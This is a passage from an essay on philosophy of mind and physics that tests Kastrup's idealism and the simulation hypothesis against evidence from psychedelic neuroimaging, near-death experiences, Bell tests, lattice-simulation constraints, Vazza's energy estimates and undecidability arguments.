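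The size of this change correlated closely with how mystical the participants said their experience was (r² = 0.81). The figure probably overstates the relationship, because six of the 16 drug sessions involved methylphenidate, which altered the brain much less and does not usually cause mystical experiences. But other researchers have found similar links. In *The unique neural signature of your trip*, Tolle, Farah and colleagues (2024) used patterns of connection in the brain to predict what people experienced on psilocybin. *What fMRI studies say about the nature of the psychedelic effect*, a 2025 review, lists a study in which feelings of boundlessness were associated with a highly connected brain pattern and a weak signal.

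These studies suggest that psychedelic experiences do match brain states, provided we look at how activity is organised as well as how much there is. Both materialists and Kastrup should expect that. Kastrup can still explain a drop in activity by saying that the person's dissociation has weakened and let in experience from outside, but he can also explain an increase as what richer experience looks like in the brain. To make a real prediction, he would have to say beforehand which experiences should go with which change.

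### Brain injuries and near-death experiences

Kastrup makes a similar argument about injuries. Some people become more prone to mystical experiences after damage to parts of the frontal or parietal lobes, and a few acquire artistic or mathematical abilities after a blow to the head. He thinks it is odd that a damaged brain should produce more experience if experience comes from the brain.

Gains in ability after a brain injury are less odd if some parts of the brain inhibit others. A lorry with a broken speed limiter can go faster than before, even though its engine is no better. Injuries also take abilities away far more often than they add them. Kastrup would need to show that the gains occur where his theory implies they should, and not merely where a region that inhibits others has stopped working.

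In his exchange with Novella, Kastrup also appealed to near-death experiences, citing an article by Pim van Lommel in *The Lancet*. Novella objected that patients describe these experiences only afterwards, so they might have formed the memories while recovering. He added that the brain often has bursts of activity during such emergencies, and that drugs such as ketamine can cause similar experiences. Kastrup answered that peer-reviewed evidence is a legitimate part of the debate. It is, but his argument depends on when the experiences took place, which peer review doesn't establish.

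### What Bell tests rule out

Kastrup's other main appeal to experiment comes from quantum physics. In a Bell test, two physicists far apart each receive one of a pair of entangled particles. Suppose each tosses a coin to choose between two measurements, and each measurement gives "yes" or "no". They score a point if their answers match, except when both coins land heads. Then they score only if their answers differ.

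Suppose also that each particle already carries a fixed answer to both measurements. The physicists could score whenever at least one coin lands tails only if all four answers were the same. But then the answers would also match when both coins land heads, and the physicists would lose that round. So they can't score more than 75% of the time on average. Quantum theory predicts that they can score about 85%, and experiments have repeatedly exceeded the 75% limit, including some since 2015 that closed the main loopholes.

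These results show that at least one of three natural assumptions is false:

- Nothing done to one particle instantly affects the other.
- The physicists' choices are independent of the particles' properties.
- Each measurement has only one result.

Quantum theory also implies *contextuality*, which means that measurements can't always reveal values that particles already had and that don't depend on what else we measure at the same time. The physicists Asher Peres and David Mermin illustrated this with nine properties of a pair of particles, arranged in a three-by-three grid. Measuring any property gives +1 or −1, and physicists can measure a whole row or column together. According to quantum theory, the three results in each row multiply to +1, as do those in the first two columns, but those in the last column multiply to −1. Nobody could fill in such a grid in advance, because the same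 nine numbers would have to give +1 when multiplied row by row and −1 when multiplied column by column.

### Do these results support idealism?

Kastrup thinks such results refute the idea that physical properties exist when nobody measures them. He told Voices of VR that each observer therefore has a separate physical world, much like everyone else's but not strictly the same.

Materialists can instead give up one of the assumptions behind the Bell test. Each of these interpretations does so without giving minds a special role:

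| Interpretation | What exists when nobody is looking | How it explains the Bell tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Bohmian mechanics** | Particles with definite positions, guided by a wave | Measuring one particle instantly affects the other, however far away it is |
| **Many-worlds** | A quantum wave that contains every possible result | Every result occurs, each in a different branch of reality |
| **Objective collapse** | A quantum wave that sometimes collapses by itself | A collapse affects both particles at once |
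| **Superdeterminism** | Particles with definite properties | The physicists' choices were never independent of those properties |

These interpretations are also consistent with contextuality. In Bohmian mechanics, for instance, particles always have positions, but the result of a spin measurement depends on the whole apparatus, so it needn't reveal a value that was there before.

Each interpretation implies something that many physicists find hard to accept, and Kastrup is entitled to prefer his own. But in the same interview he says that there are about 14 families of interpretation and that nobody has found an experiment that distinguishes between them. If so, the experiments can't have refuted a physical reality that is independent of observers, because several of those interpretations include one.

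Kastrup says he follows Rovelli's relational interpretation for its simplicity. But Rovelli's observers don't need minds, so Kastrup has to add the claim that they do, and no quantum experiment supports his version over Rovelli's.

The simulation hypothesis fits the Bell tests just as easily. If a program computes both particles, it can use both coin tosses to work out the answers, so the distance between the particles in our world doesn't matter. This fit is no better as evidence than Kastrup's reading, since the program could equally have produced a world in which nobody scored above 75%.

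### Looking for a grid in space

Physicists who simulate the particles inside atomic nuclei usually replace continuous space and time with a grid of points. *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (Beane, Davoudi and Savage, 2012) asked what we would notice if somebody had simulated our universe the same way. On a cubic grid, moving along the lines is slightly different from moving diagonally. The difference would matter only for particles with enormous energies, such as the most extreme cosmic rays, which might then arrive more often from some directions than others, in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube.

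Cosmic rays become very rare above a certain energy, and physicists usually attribute this to collisions with radiation left over from the Big Bang. If space were simulated on a coarse grid, the grid would have cut them off at a lower energy. Beane and colleagues concluded that if there is a grid, its points are no more than about 10⁻²⁷ metres apart, roughly a trillionth of the width of a proton.

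A cubic pattern would not prove that we live in a simulation, since space might have a grid-like structure of its own. Finding no pattern would prove even less, because Beane and colleagues assumed that the simulators use an ordinary, non-quantum computer and the crudest kind of grid, as early human simulations did. They acknowledged that better methods, which physicists already use, would hide many of the signs. Bostrom adds that covering the whole universe with a uniform grid would be very wasteful, and that simulators could fake the results of any experiment we tried.

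### How much energy would a simulated Earth need?

In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), the astrophysicist Franco Vazza argues that no universe like ours could simulate ours, because storing and processing information takes energy. He uses a principle from black hole physics to estimate how much information a region of space can contain. Just storing the information for the visible universe in full detail would take about 10³⁰ times as much energy as the visible universe contains.

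Vazza then considers a simulation of the Earth alone, with only enough detail to match our experiments. He argues that it would have to be fine enough to track the high-energy neutrinos that pass through the planet, which would require about 1.65 × 10⁵¹ bits. Storing these would take 4.3 × 10³⁵ ergs, about as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes, which an advanced civilisation might manage. Running the simulation would be harder. Even on a black hole, which Vazza takes to be the fastest possible computer, each simulated second could take up to 100 million years. At that rate, a computer that started at the Big Bang would have simulated just over two minutes of our history by now.

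The estimate depends heavily on the length of the simulation's time steps. Vazza chose steps short enough to follow the neutrinos. He calculates that if the simulators could use steps as long as the shortest time anyone has measured directly, a simulated second would take three hours or less, though the power required would still be astronomical.

Bostrom objects that Vazza has refuted a kind of simulation that nobody needs to run, because simulators could leave out any detail that nobody inspects. Edge and Brown (2026) made a similar objection in a commentary on Vazza's paper. They say that only experience needs simulating, so Bostrom's argument depends on the philosophy of mind, not astrophysics. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* explains their objection at greater length. According to that essay, Vazza devotes just one paragraph to the possibility of simulating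 only experience, claiming that keeping many people's experiences consistent would "quickly escalate" into something like simulating the planet.

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder gives a better reason to doubt that simulators could take such shortcuts, which is that small-scale processes affect large-scale ones (reported in Neukart, Indset and colleagues, 2022, *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis*). Climate scientists can't compute every gust of wind, so they use approximations, and they know which ones work only because they can compare them with real weather. Simulators would need a program that recognised what people were about to examine and filled it in without ever contradicting what anyone had already seen. Bostrom answers that they could correct mistakes by editing our memories or restarting from an earlier point. If they could, the lack of visible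 mistakes wouldn't be evidence for or against a simulation.

Vazza's argument also assumes that the simulators' universe works like ours. He tested this assumption by generating a million imaginary universes with different values for six constants, including the speed of light and the strength of gravity. In some of them, simulators could run the low-detail Earth in real time on roughly the power of one nuclear reactor. He says that if the simulators' physical laws were entirely different from ours, we could conclude nothing. A conscious character in *Pac-Man* could not work out from its maze that our world has gravity or a third dimension.

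### Does undecidability rule out a simulation?

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, try to show that no computer could simulate our universe, however powerful it was. They rely mainly on the logician Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent system of rules able to express basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Their argument runs roughly like this:

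1. A complete theory of physics that a computer could use would be a system of this kind.
2. So there would be truths about the universe that the theory could not prove.
3. No algorithm could produce these truths, so something non-algorithmic must be at work in nature.
4. Every simulation is an algorithm.
5. So our universe is not a simulation.

In *Provability vs. Execution*, Redden (2025) replies that a computer can follow rules without being able to prove everything about what they lead to. In the Game of Life, the grid of squares that Rosenberg used in his argument about consciousness, no general method can determine whether a given pattern will eventually settle down. Yet a laptop can run the game, because it only has to work out one step at a time. To rule out a simulation, physicists would have to find a process in nature whose next step depends on solving a problem that no computer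 can solve, and nobody has found one.

This reply defeats the argument at its third step. Faizal and colleagues give examples of undecidable questions in physics, such as whether a material has a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. But the proof concerns idealised materials of unlimited size, and simulating a finite piece of material would never require an answer to that question. They also appeal to the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that human mathematicians can grasp truths that no computer could prove. If that were right, nobody could simulate a mathematician on an ordinary computer, but many logicians reject the argument because it assumes we can know that our own reasoning is consistent.

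The fourth step depends on what base reality is like. Our computers run algorithms, but if nature can do something non-algorithmic, a civilisation might build a machine that does it too.

### What could count against each view?

The clearest evidence against materialism would be someone learning something while their brain was inactive. Doctors could display a random number near a patient whose heart had stopped, but only while electrodes detected no brain activity. If several patients later reported the right numbers, and nobody could have told them, most materialists would struggle to explain it. The test is practical, but it would need many patients because few survive and fewer remember anything. Correct reports would support dualism as much as idealism. Kastrup's view would not be refuted if no patient reported the right number, because he doesn't claim that people without brain activity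 can read numbers.

Kastrup's idealism is harder to test. Theories of objective collapse predict slight heating or faint radiation that ordinary quantum theory does not, and physicists are looking for both. So far they have ruled out some versions of these theories. If they found either effect, they would have good evidence that physical properties can become definite without an observer, and Kastrup would lose his quantum argument. He could still say that the collapse is what some mental process looks like. Nobody could report back on his claim about death, since on his view the separate person no longer exists after dying.

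We can easily imagine evidence that we live in a simulation. Bostrom suggests that a window might appear in front of you where you could read that you are in one and follow a link for more information. Evidence against it would have to be indirect, such as discovering dangers that almost no civilisation survives. Neukart and colleagues propose creating simulations that run further simulations and checking whether the chain runs out of computing power. We could learn about our own situation from this only if our simulators' computer obeyed the same laws as ours.

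One discovery would bear on both disputes. If the simulators let you inspect their computer, you might find that you had no body outside it and that your whole mind was a program. You would still know you were conscious, so you would have to reject Kastrup's claim that private minds need metabolism. But you could make this discovery only if the simulators allowed it, and you would have to trust that what they showed you wasn't part of the program.
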